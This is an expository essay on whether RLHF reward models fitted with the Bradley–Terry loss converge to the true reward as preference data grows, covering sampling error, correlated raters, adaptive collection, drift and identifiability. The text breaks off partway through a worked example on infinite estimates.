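# Do learned reward models converge to the true reward as preference data grows?

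## What is supposed to converge to what?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly large language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers collect records of which of two responses people preferred, and fit a reward model to them. This model, usually a neural network, gives each prompt and response a number, and developers then train the language model to write responses that score well on it. Because the reward model replaces human judgement during that training, its accuracy is important. A common argument is that, with enough records, the recorded preferences match the real ones, and the reward model fitted to them matches the true reward behind people's choices.

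### From a prompt to a trained policy

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard procedure into four stages: supervised fine-tuning, generating preference data, reward modelling, and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained language model to imitate good human-written responses. This produces a first policy, which is the system in training, described by the probabilities it assigns to the possible responses to each prompt.

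To generate preference data, developers draw a prompt from a collection, sample two responses, and ask a rater to pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma"; GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting training example for the reward model consists of the prompt, the winning response and the losing response.

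Raters often record how strongly they prefer one response to another. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale that raters of early Claude models used, which ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other and had no option for a tie. Almost all developers reduce such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model. The strength of a preference can then show up only in how often raters choose each response. Nearly all raters pick the same response when it is much better, and their choices split when the two are close.

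The reward model usually begins as a pretrained language model. Developers replace its final output layer with one that returns a single number. Liu and colleagues write the simplest version as r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the response, φ(x, y) is a list of features the network computes from the text, and η is a list of weights. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, φ(x, y) contains 4,096 numbers. In current practice, training adjusts the whole network along with η.

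Last comes the policy. Developers adjust it to maximise

average reward − τ × KL divergence from the reference policy,

where the reference policy is typically the fine-tuned model from the first stage and τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is a measure, zero only for identical distributions, of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting towards responses whose high scores come from mistakes in the reward model.

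### The distributions behind a dataset

The real preferences in the argument are a set of probabilities, together called the preference distribution. For each prompt and each pair of responses A and B, let p\*(A over B) be the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity over a target population of raters, who may disagree. A value of 0.7 may mean that every rater picks A 70 per cent of the time, or that 70 per cent of raters always pick A.

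Nobody observes p\* directly, but developers can use a finite dataset to compute the empirical preference distribution, p̂(A over B), which is the fraction of comparisons between A and B that A won.

The pair-sampling distribution describes how often raters see each prompt and pair of responses, whichever response they prefer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows how to separate this distribution from the preferences, starting from the joint probability of a prompt, a winner and a loser. Suppose that A beats B on a certain prompt in 30 per cent of all records, and B beats A on the same prompt in 10 per cent. Then the pair-sampling distribution gives this comparison a weight of 40 per cent, and p\*(A over B) is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Developers can change the 40 per cent by choosing other prompts or sampling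 responses differently, but the 0.75 depends on the raters.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A table of probabilities for pairs is not yet a reward. To get from one to the other, the argument needs an assumption about how a number attached to each response turns into choices between responses, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

p\*(A over B) = σ(r\*(A) − r\*(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

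Here r\* is the true reward, the function assumed to generate the raters' choices. It may differ from the intended reward, which is what the designers want the reward model to measure. When two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives 0.5. As the gap widens, the probability that a rater chooses the higher-reward response approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 in work on chess, together with a procedure for computing the scores, which he called *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths (Newman, 2022, *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model independently in 1952 and gave it its name. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the many assumptions from which one can derive it. An early derivation, by I. J.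 Good in 1955, requires only that the odds on A against C equal the odds on A against B times the odds on B against C. Another assumes that a rater perceives each response's reward with a random error and picks whichever response then looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape, the choices obey the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

Take one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. A's reward is 1 higher than B's, so A beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.731. B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability σ(2) = 0.881. The odds are about 2.72 to 1 for A against B and for B against C, and about 7.39 to 1 for A against C, which is the product of the other two odds. Adding 5 to all three rewards would not change these figures, because only differences enter the formula,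 so one can fix C's reward at 0 by convention. The rewards do not determine the pair-sampling distribution, so raters might see the three pairs equally often or might never see A beside C.

Fitting runs the formula backwards, from choices to rewards. For each record, a candidate reward r incurs the loss

log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))).

The loss is 0.313 if r scores the winner 1 higher than the loser, 0.693 if it scores them equally, and 1.313 if it scores the loser 1 higher. Summed over all records, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model with reward r assigns to the recorded choices. The reward with the lowest total loss is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate, the one under which those choices are most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this procedure is logistic regression on reward differences.

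Suppose raters compare each pair in the example 100 times, and A beats B 70 times, B beats C 75 times, and A beats C 88 times. The empirical preference distribution is then 0.70, 0.75 and 0.88. No reward reproduces all three figures. A reward that matched the odds of A over B (7/3) and B over C (3) would put the odds of A over C at their product, 7, but the recorded odds are 88/12, or about 7.33. With C fixed at 0, the maximum likelihood estimate is about 1.11 for B and 1.97 for A, which implies probabilities of 0.703, 0.752 and 0.878. So even with only three responses, the fitted reward differs slightly from the true one, and its probabilities differ slightly from the recorded frequencies.

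### The claim

The common argument makes two claims about what happens as the number of records grows, and they concern different objects.

One claim is that the data approach the preference distribution, so p̂(A over B) tends to p\*(A over B). In the example, the recorded 0.70 and 0.75 should both move towards 0.731, and the 0.88 towards 0.881. This claim is only about how often each response is preferred, and doesn't depend on fitting a reward model.

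The second claim is that the fitted reward, r̂, approaches the true reward, r\*, in the sense that r̂(A) − r̂(B) tends to r\*(A) − r\*(B). With C at 0, the estimates 1.97 and 1.11 move towards 2 and 1. This claim depends on the choice model, the functions that the developers allow the reward model to be, and the training that selects one of them. The usual proof uses the population loss, which is the training loss averaged over the whole data-generating distribution. Under the right conditions, the true reward minimises this loss. Only this second kind of convergence is enough for policy training, because the policy will write responses that no rater has compared and the reward model has to score them all.

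Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, assert the second convergence as a theorem. Their system, MAGPIE, trains several cooperating agents, each with a "teacher" who compares short stretches of that agent's behaviour. The theorem assumes that N comparisons are drawn independently from a distribution that covers the whole relevant region of situations and actions, that the true reward belongs to the bounded class of functions from which the fitted reward comes, and that the fitted reward has the lowest loss in that class. Then, as N goes to infinity, the largest error of the fitted reward anywhere in the region tends to zero in probability, up to a positive rescaling and a constant shift of the true reward. The paper summarises the result as showing that, with enough comparisons, "the reward model converges to the teacher's true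 judgment criteria".

The theorem cites an assumption that the teacher always chooses the stretch of behaviour with the higher total reward, but its proof gives the teacher Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the teacher sometimes chooses the other one. The proof needs these probabilities because the choices of a teacher who never errs reveal only which total is larger, not by how much. The experiments use hand-written scoring rules as teachers, so they give no evidence either way on the question for human raters.

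Other papers state the conclusion more briefly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) states in one line of a proof that RLHF recovers the true reward exactly if the class of rewards contains it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the log-odds that one response is preferred to another equal the difference between their true rewards. For a related method that fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lets the dataset grow to infinity to work with the population loss directly, but notes that real datasets are always finite.

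### Consistency and finite samples

The question is whether learned reward models are consistent in the statistical sense. An estimate is consistent if it converges in probability to its target as the sample grows. This means that for any margin of error, however small, the probability of missing the target by more than that margin tends to zero.

The definition of consistency concerns only the limit and doesn't specify how many comparisons are needed. For example, a procedure could score every response 0 until it has a billion comparisons and compute the maximum likelihood estimate from then on. This procedure is consistent if the maximum likelihood estimate is, but it would be useless to a developer with fewer than a billion comparisons.

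A finite-sample guarantee bounds the error for a given number of records N, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. Mu and colleagues give one alongside their limit theorem. Their bound on the average squared error is a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the Rademacher complexity of the reward class, which measures how well functions in the class can fit random noise, and so how easily they overfit. The second is √(log(1/δ)/N), which halves when N quadruples. A rich reward class can make the first term large at any N a developer can afford, but consistency still holds if that term goes to zero as N grows. Pukdee and colleagues also separate consistency from speed. They show that the Bradley–Terry loss has the right target, then treat the rate of convergence as a further question whose answer depends on how developers collect the data.

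### What the argument assumes

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) is more explicit than most papers about its conditions. Its numbered assumptions include independent data with choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, a true reward of the form being fitted, and coverage. The full argument from records of choices to a reward model that measures what its designers want needs seven conditions.

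- Independent sampling: each record is a fresh draw from one fixed process, and no record influences another.
- Identifiability: two different rewards never produce the same preference distribution, apart from stated changes such as a constant shift.
- Coverage: the data contain the comparisons needed to fix the reward wherever developers will use it.
- Correct choice model: raters choose with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the true reward.
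- Realisability: the true reward lies in the class of functions that developers fit.
- Successful fitting: training finds the reward with the lowest loss in that class, or one very near it.
- Raters whose choices express the intended reward: the reward that generates the choices is the one the designers want the model to measure.

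## Why does the recorded distribution of preferences approach the real one, and how quickly?

### One pair with many judgements

Suppose that m raters, drawn independently from the target population, compare the same two responses, A and B. Each judgement counts as 1 if the rater picks A and 0 if the rater picks B. The average of the judgements is p̂(A over B), and each judgement has expected value p\*(A over B), or p for short. The average converges in probability to p as m grows, by the law of large numbers.

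A single judgement has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent judgements add, so the sum of all m has variance mp(1 − p). Dividing the sum by m gives p̂ and divides the variance by m², leaving p(1 − p)/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that p̂ differs from p by ε or more is at most p(1 − p)/(mε²). For any fixed ε > 0, this bound tends to zero as m grows.

The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/m), is the square root of the variance and gives the typical difference between the recorded share and p. For A against B in the running example, p is 0.731, and the standard error is 0.044 at 100 judgements and 0.0044 at 10,000. The recorded figure of 0.70 after 100 judgements is therefore an ordinary result, less than one standard error from p. Each further decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many judgements.

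Chebyshev's inequality is loose for yes-or-no judgements. Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter limit that doesn't depend on p:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

With 10,000 judgements, the chance that p̂ misses 0.731 by 0.02 or more is at most 4.9 per cent by Chebyshev's inequality and at most 0.07 per cent by Hoeffding's. About 18,400 judgements are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to put p̂ within 0.01 of p with 95 per cent confidence, whatever p is.

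### Many pairs at once

We can treat each combination of prompt, winner and loser in a preference dataset as a cell, and compare the cell's share of the n records with its true probability. The three-response example has six cells, because either response can win in each of its three pairs. The total variation distance between the recorded and true distributions is half the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between share and probability.

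The single-pair calculation extends to k cells. The recorded frequency of a cell with probability q has a standard error of at most √(q/n). These bounds sum to at most √(k/n), which they reach when all cells are equally likely, so the expected total variation distance is at most ½√(k/n). *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021) gives the matching tail bound, which is that the distance exceeds ½√(k/n) by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer, 2020) cites earlier work showing that no estimator can improve on the order √(k/n) for every distribution on k cells.

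With six cells and 10,000 records, the expected distance is at most 0.012. A dataset covering a million pairs has two million cells, so the same guarantee requires about 3.3 billion records, or 3,300 per pair.

### Pairs that raters judge only once

Developers do not collect thousands of judgements for each pair. Liu and colleagues contrast RLHF with standard ranking problems, such as rating chess players, which compare a fixed set of items repeatedly. In RLHF, language models generate new responses, so a new record usually contains a new pair. If a rater judges a pair once, p̂ for that pair is 0 or 1. When p is 0.731, the error is 0.269 or 0.731, with an average of 0.393. Ten times as many records of this kind cover ten times as many pairs, but the average error per pair stays the same.

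In principle the law of large numbers still applies, because the number of possible responses is finite. With enough records, every pair of responses that developers sample with positive probability would appear many times. But no dataset will come near the size required, because a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

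Cohen and colleagues quote a 2013 result from Berend and Kontorovich that bounds the expected total variation distance between the recorded distribution and the real one. For n records, let Λ be the total probability of all cells rarer than 1/n, plus 1/(2√n) times the sum of √q over the remaining cells, where q is a cell's probability. The expected distance then lies between Λ/4 − 1/(4√n) and Λ. If every cell is rarer than 1/n, Λ equals 1, and the expected distance stays above 0.249 even with a million records. When the cells far outnumber the records, the distance is close to 1, because nearly all the probability belongs to comparisons that the dataset doesn't contain. For any one distribution on a countable set of cells, the distance goes to zero as the number of records grows. But Cohen and colleagues point out that with infinitely many cells, no rate holds for all distributions, so nobody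 can say in advance how many records are enough.

### Using the similarity between pairs

Total variation distance treats two responses that differ by a comma as unrelated. An alternative is to represent each record by d numbers, such as the features a language model computes from the text, and count nearby records as similar. For a single number, the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem of 1933 shows that the recorded share of values below any threshold converges to the true share, at all thresholds simultaneously. Varadarajan showed in 1958 that recorded distributions also converge in much more general spaces. With probability 1, the average of every bounded continuous function over the records converges to its true average.

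Mathematicians often measure the speed using the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) traces the basic rate to Dudley in 1968. For a distribution with a density on a bounded region of d-dimensional space, with d above 2, the expected distance shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of records. Halving the distance therefore takes 2^d times as many records, which is 1,024 times as many when d is 10 and about 10^1233 times as many when d is 4,096, the dimension for the smallest LLaMA model.

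In high dimensions, the recorded distribution approaches the real one slowly because the records leave much of the space empty. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, divide a d-dimensional cube into about n small cubes, with sides proportional to n^(−1/d), and draw n points uniformly at random. A fixed share of the small cubes is likely to receive no point. Much of the probability in those cubes lies at a distance of order n^(−1/d) from the nearest point, and when d is large that distance barely falls as n grows.

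Real text doesn't fill feature space evenly. Weed and Bach prove that the convergence rate depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension, which can be far below d if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. They also show that convergence can be much faster at small n than in the limit. Both results mean that convergence for language may be faster than d alone implies, but they give no usable rate until someone measures the intrinsic dimension of preference data. Even if the error shrank as n^(−1/20), convergence would be too slow to rely on.

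### Convergence of the average loss

Fitting a reward model doesn't require the whole distribution of records, because training compares only the average losses of the candidate rewards. Each of the distances above measures the largest gap between a recorded average and a true average over some family of functions. For total variation, the family contains every function with values between 0 and 1, as *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) explains. For the simplest Wasserstein distance, it contains every function that changes no faster than its input. The losses used in training can form a far smaller family.

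For one candidate fixed in advance, the loss on each record is a random number, and its average over n independent records approaches the population loss with an error of order 1/√n, whether or not any pair appears twice. Suppose a million different pairs are each judged once, and the first response in every pair has a reward 1 higher than the second. Every p̂ is 0 or 1, but the share of comparisons that the first response wins will be about 0.731, with a standard error of 0.0004. A model can pool these records if it assumes that every pair has the same reward gap, and it would then estimate that gap as 1, give or take about 0.002.

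Without such an assumption, the pooling fails. A reward class that can score every response separately can include a candidate that scores the recorded winner 10 above the loser in each of the million pairs. This candidate's loss on the dataset is almost zero, whereas the true reward has an average loss of 0.582, because even a perfect model cannot predict which raters will choose the less likely response. If fresh raters judged the same pairs, 39 per cent of them would contradict the first judgement, and the memorising candidate's average loss would be about 3.9. (The data do not stop the gap from growing beyond 10, which leads to the infinite estimates discussed in the next section.) Because training picks its candidate after seeing the records, the recorded loss must be close to the population loss for all candidates at once.

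The simplest case in which this holds is a finite class. Suppose there are M candidate rewards and none of them ever separates two responses by more than 5, so that the loss varies over a range of 5. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate and adding up the failure probabilities gives

Pr(any candidate's recorded loss misses its population loss by ε or more) ≤ 2M e^(−2nε²/25).

With a million candidates, about 88,000 records are enough to keep every miss below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. With a trillion candidates, the number rises to about 157,000. The number of possible prompts and responses doesn't appear in the formula, and the number of candidates enters only through its logarithm. Neural networks form an infinite class, so they need other measures of size, such as the Rademacher complexity in the bound of Mu and colleagues.

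For language, recorded preferences approach real ones on average, but not for individual pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show that the population loss weights each comparison by its probability of being sampled. A fitted model can therefore have nearly the lowest possible loss and still be badly wrong about comparisons that raters rarely see. How well it predicts a comparison absent from the data depends on how the reward class connects that comparison to those in the data.

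### When the same raters supply many labels

The proof of the law of large numbers relied on independence to add the variances. Labels from one rater are rarely independent draws from the population, because a rater who likes long answers likes them from one comparison to the next.

Let each of 50 raters supply 200 labels, 10,000 in all, on comparisons where the population prefers the first response with probability 0.731. Suppose that two labels from the same rater have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, an illustrative figure. This corresponds to personal probabilities that vary between raters with a standard deviation of 0.14, so that many raters fall between 0.59 and 0.87. With L labels from each rater, the correlated pairs of labels multiply the variance of the average by

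1 + (L − 1)ρ = 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9.

The 10,000 labels therefore carry as much information as about 480 independent ones (10,000 / 20.9). The standard error is 0.020. A developer who used the formula for independent labels would get 0.0044 and report a margin of error less than a quarter of the correct size.

More labels from the same people hardly help. At 400 labels each, the 20,000 labels are worth 489 independent ones, and however many the 50 raters supply, the total never exceeds 50/0.1 = 500. The average then converges to the preferences of those 50 people, which typically differ from the population's by about 0.02. Recruiting more people works much better:

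| Raters | Labels from each | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 478 |
| 50 | 400 | 20,000 | 489 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,263 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to other clusters of records. If a rater ranks four responses to a prompt and developers split the ranking into six comparisons, all six records come from the same rater, for the same prompt, at the same time.

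The recorded distribution can converge even when records depend on one another. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds on the expected error to Markov chains and to sequences in which the dependence between two records fades as the gap between them grows. The dependence created by a rater's lasting tastes doesn't fade, since the rater's first and ten-thousandth labels reflect the same person. The recorded distribution therefore converges to the population's preferences only if the number of raters grows along with the number of labels.

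### When earlier answers determine later questions

Developers can save labelling effort by choosing each comparison based on earlier answers, for instance by asking about the pairs on which the current reward model is least certain. The records are then no longer independent draws from one fixed process, because each comparison depends on previous labels. Liu and colleagues survey such methods and note that statistical guarantees for reward models must allow for this dependence.

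Part of the argument still holds if the selection rule uses only past records. The next rater still picks A with probability p\*(A over B), regardless of why that pair was chosen, so each judgement's deviation from its own probability has an expected value of zero given the past. These deviations still average out, and Azuma's version of Hoeffding's inequality applies to them.

Frequencies for individual pairs can nevertheless be biased. Suppose developers ask about each of many pairs once, and ask again only if the first response won. With p = 0.731 throughout, the average of p̂ over the pairs tends to 0.633, because a loss on the first question ends the questioning and leaves p̂ at 0. Pooling all the labels removes the bias, because each pair yields an average of 1.265 wins from 1.731 labels, a ratio of 0.731. The Bradley–Terry loss adds up records in the same way, so this selection rule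 alone doesn't distort its result.

A greater danger is that the rule stops collecting the comparisons that would correct a mistake. If A loses its first comparison with B, which happens 27 per cent of the time, and the system never shows A again, even unlimited data about other responses may not correct the error. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) analyses a rule that avoids this. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards, given the user's answers so far. In each round it draws two rewards from this distribution, works out the best policy for each, runs both policies, and asks the user which run was better.

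Novoseller and colleagues prove by contradiction that the sampled rewards converge to the true reward with probability 1 − δ, where δ is chosen beforehand. Suppose the algorithm tried some action only finitely often. Its uncertainty about that action's reward would then never shrink, so it would eventually sample a reward high enough to make the action look worth trying again, which contradicts the assumption.

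The theorem covers finitely many situations and actions, and it assumes that the probability of preferring a run rises linearly with the difference in reward, which isn't true of the Bradley–Terry curve. The algorithm also performed well in simulations with Bradley–Terry choices, but these tested the policies it learned on three small control problems, and a formula made the choices instead of human users. Adaptive collection is therefore compatible with consistency when the collection rule keeps exploring, but this proof doesn't extend to reward models for language.

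### When preferences or prompts change

The law of large numbers also assumes that p stays the same while the data come in. If p falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.6 over a year of even data collection, the recorded frequency approaches 0.7, the average over the year. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same year brings the frequency closer to 0.7, but the raters' preference at the end of the year is 0.6.

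Developers can discard old records to track current preferences more closely, but the estimate becomes noisier. Suppose that p drifts by 0.01 a month and that 1,000 labels arrive each month for comparisons of one kind. An average over the past twelve months lags behind the current p by 0.06, with a standard error of 0.004. An average over the past month lags by only 0.005, but its standard error is 0.014. A window of about seven weeks minimizes the total error, which is then typically 0.014. Collecting at the same pace for another ten years wouldn't reduce that error. It is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of labels collected per month, so halving it takes eight times as many labels per month.

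A change in the prompts can shift the pair-sampling distribution without changing the preference distribution for any given question. For example, if users begin to ask more programming questions, the old records remain valid evidence about the comparisons they contain, but the average loss estimated from them gives programming too little weight. A reward model that does well on that average may do poorly on the questions users now ask.

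## Why does the fitted reward then approach the true reward?

With enough independent records and a reward class that isn't too rich, the average loss on the dataset is close to the population loss for every candidate reward at once. The consistency proof first identifies the rewards that minimise the population loss, then uses this closeness to show that the reward with the lowest loss on the dataset must end up near them.

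### The expected loss for one pair

Take one prompt and two responses, A and B, and write p for p\*(A over B). Under a candidate reward r, A wins with probability q = σ(r(A) − r(B)). A record costs −log q if A wins and −log(1 − q) if B wins, so the expected loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Adding and subtracting the same expression with p in place of q splits it into an entropy and a KL divergence:

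entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

KL divergence = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The entropy measures how unpredictable the raters are on this pair, and no choice of r changes it. The KL divergence is the extra loss from using q when the truth is p. It can't be negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Applying this to t = q/p and to t = (1 − q)/(1 − p) shows that the divergence is at least (p − q) + (q − p) = 0, and that it equals zero only if q = p.

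In the running example, A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, so p is 0.731 and the entropy is 0.582. A candidate that scores the two equally has an expected loss of 0.693, of which 0.111 is KL divergence. A candidate that scores A 2 higher than B has an expected loss of 0.665, of which 0.083 is KL divergence. The expected loss falls to 0.582 only when the gap is 1.

### The minimum of the population loss

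The population loss averages these expected losses over the pair-sampling distribution. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it therefore equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and modelled choice probabilities. (Records that pair a response with itself cost log 2 under any reward, so they only add to the constant.)

The split holds for any preference distribution, even one where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the minimum when the model can assign any number to each pair, without building it from two separate scores. The best number is then the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)), which is infinite when p is 0 or 1.

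A reward model cannot represent every set of preference probabilities, because it gives each response one score and computes each probability from the difference between two scores. Two assumptions ensure that it can still represent p\*. If the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, some reward r\* reproduces p\* exactly on every comparison. If the class is realisable, r\* is one of the candidates. The average KL divergence at r\* is then zero, so r\* minimises the population loss. Any other minimiser must also have an average divergence of zero. Since KL divergence is never negative, that minimiser's probabilities must match p\* on every comparison, except perhaps on a set of comparisons that raters have zero probability of seeing.

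Pukdee and colleagues first state this result for any preferences that a Bradley–Terry model can represent, but in the proof they also assume that r\* is in the class of reward functions being fitted. They make this assumption explicit in the corollary that follows. It matters in practice because a small network could fail to express r\* even if every rater's preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model.

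If the fitted reward matches the true preference probabilities, it also matches the true reward differences, because σ is strictly increasing. When σ(r(A) − r(B)) = σ(r\*(A) − r\*(B)) = p, both differences equal the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). These differences identify the reward only up to a constant shift for each prompt, as the next section explains. The match also depends on coverage, because it holds only for pairs that raters might see and pairs connected by a chain of such comparisons. If the data link A to B and B to C, adding those two differences gives the difference between A and C.

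The inversion from probability to reward gap is much more sensitive to error when the probability is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5. Near p = 0.731, an error of 0.01 in the probability changes the reward gap by about 0.05. At p = 0.99, underestimating the probability by 0.01 reduces the gap by 0.70, and overestimating it by 0.01 makes the gap infinite.

### From the population loss to the dataset

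Developers can't compute the population loss. They find r̂, the reward with the lowest average loss on n records, and the proof has to show that r̂ approaches r\*. Abraham Wald proved the consistency of maximum likelihood by an argument of this kind in 1949, and Whitney Newey and Daniel McFadden set out a general version in a handbook chapter of 1994. It rests on two conditions:

- Uniform convergence: let U be the largest difference, over all candidates, between the recorded average loss and the population loss. Then U tends to zero in probability.
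- A well-separated minimum: for every margin ε there is a fixed amount g > 0 such that any candidate further than ε from r\* has a population loss at least g above the minimum.

Write L for the population loss and L̂ for the recorded average. Then

L(r̂) − L(r\*) = [L(r̂) − L̂(r̂)] + [L̂(r̂) − L̂(r\*)] + [L̂(r\*) − L(r\*)].

The outer brackets are at most U each. The middle one is zero or negative, because r\* is a candidate and r̂ has the lowest recorded loss of any candidate. So the population loss of r̂ exceeds the minimum by at most 2U. If 2U < g, then r̂ lies within ε of r\*. The probability that 2U < g tends to 1 as n grows, so r̂ is consistent.

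The proof uses independent sampling to show that U tends to zero, although the previous section described some kinds of dependence that still let averages converge. It uses successful fitting to bound the middle bracket. If training stops at a reward whose recorded loss is s above the lowest, the bound becomes 2U + s, and the proof works only if s also tends to zero. The proof doesn't use the last condition on the list, that raters' choices express the intended reward, so the estimate converges to whatever reward generates the choices.

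Pukdee and colleagues use the curvature of the loss to show that its minimum is well separated. For a pair with reward gap d, the second derivative of the expected loss is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is 0.25 at d = 0 and shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. If all candidate rewards lie between −B and B, no gap exceeds 2B, so the curvature is at least c = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)). The excess loss is then at least c/2 times the average squared error in the reward gaps. This lower bound weakens quickly as B grows, since c falls from 0.105 when B is 1 to 0.000045 when B is 5.

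The average in that result is again weighted by the pair-sampling distribution. Suppose a candidate reward is right about every pair except one. It overstates that pair's true gap of 1 by 10, and raters see the pair once in a million comparisons. The candidate's excess loss is then about 0.0000024. If the pair were rarer, the excess loss would be smaller, but the largest error would still be 10. A theorem about the largest error therefore needs a stronger coverage assumption than one about the average error. Mu and colleagues assert a theorem of the first kind for MAGPIE.

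The proof also gives a poor estimate of how quickly the fitted reward approaches the true one. Suppose all the records concern A and B, and the candidates are a million possible gaps between −5 and 5, including the true gap of 1. The previous section's calculation gives U below 0.05 after about 88,000 records, with 95 per cent confidence. The excess loss is then at most 0.1, which allows any fitted gap from 0.05 to 2.11. Guaranteeing a fitted gap within about 0.1 of the true one takes about 875 million records by this method. The actual error is far smaller than these bounds, because candidates that are close together have nearly the same chance errors in their losses, and these errors cancel when the candidates are compared.

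### The size of the remaining error

A finer calculation looks only at rewards near the truth. For m judgements of A against B, the average loss has slope σ(d) − p̂ at gap d, where p̂ is the share that A won. The estimate d̂ sits where the slope is zero. Close to the true gap d\*, the slope changes at the rate p(1 − p), so

d̂ − d\* ≈ (p̂ − p) / (p(1 − p)).

By the central limit theorem, p̂ − p is approximately normal with standard error √(p(1 − p)/m). Dividing by p(1 − p) leaves d̂ approximately normal around d\*, with standard error

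1 / √(m p(1 − p)).

The quantity m p(1 − p) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around its maximum. In the running example p(1 − p) is 0.197, so the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.23 at 100 judgements and 0.023 at 10,000. Winning 70 of 100 judgements gives an estimate of log(70/30) = 0.85, which is within one standard error of 1. A comparison is most informative when the two responses are equally good. At p = 0.99, the same precision takes about 25 times as many judgements as at p = 0.5, because nearly every judgement favours the same response and so adds little information.

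Comparisons with a third response, C, also make the estimated difference between A and B more precise. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats the comparisons as an electrical network. Each compared pair is a wire whose conductance is the pair's Fisher information, and the variance of an estimated difference corresponds to the effective resistance between the two responses. With 100 judgements per pair, the wire between A and B has a conductance of 19.7. The route through C joins wires of 10.5 and 19.7 end to end, which adds 6.8. The total is 26.5, so the standard error for A against B falls from 0.23 to √(1/26.5) = 0.19.

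The same reasoning applies to a reward of the form η · φ(x, y) with a fixed number of features. For large n, the estimated weights are approximately normal around the true weights, with covariance matrix I⁻¹/n, where I is the average, over the pairs that raters see, of p(1 − p) times the outer product of the feature difference φ(A) − φ(B) with itself. This requires I to be invertible, which means that the compared responses must differ along every direction in feature space.

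In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, the fitted reward approached the true reward slowly. They generated choices from a known reward with values between −1 and 1, computed by a small two-layer network over 16 items, and fitted a network of the same shape. The typical error of the fitted reward was 0.242 with 128 records, 0.191 with 2,048 and 0.098 with 131,072. The error therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 with 1,024 times as many records, whereas it would have fallen by a factor of 32 if it had shrunk like 1/√n over that whole range, where n is the number of records. One possible reason is that the theory describes the network with the lowest loss, whereas they trained each network for a fixed 200 passes through the data.

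### When no finite estimate exists

Suppose ten raters compare A and B, and all of them pick A. The model assigns these records a probability of σ(d)^10, which keeps rising as the gap d grows and never reaches a maximum. The maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is therefore infinite, although the true gap may be 1. If the true gap is 1, each rater picks A with probability p = 0.731, and ten judgements are unanimous 4.4 per cent of the time. A single judgement is always unanimous, so it always gives an infinite estimate. When p is 0.99, even a hundred judgements are unanimous 37 per cent of the time.

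With more than two responses, the estimate can be infinite even if every response has won and lost. Take four responses with these records:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 3, B wins 1 |
| C and D | C wins 2, D wins 2 |
| A and C | A wins 5, C wins 0 |
| B and D | B wins 4, D wins 0 |

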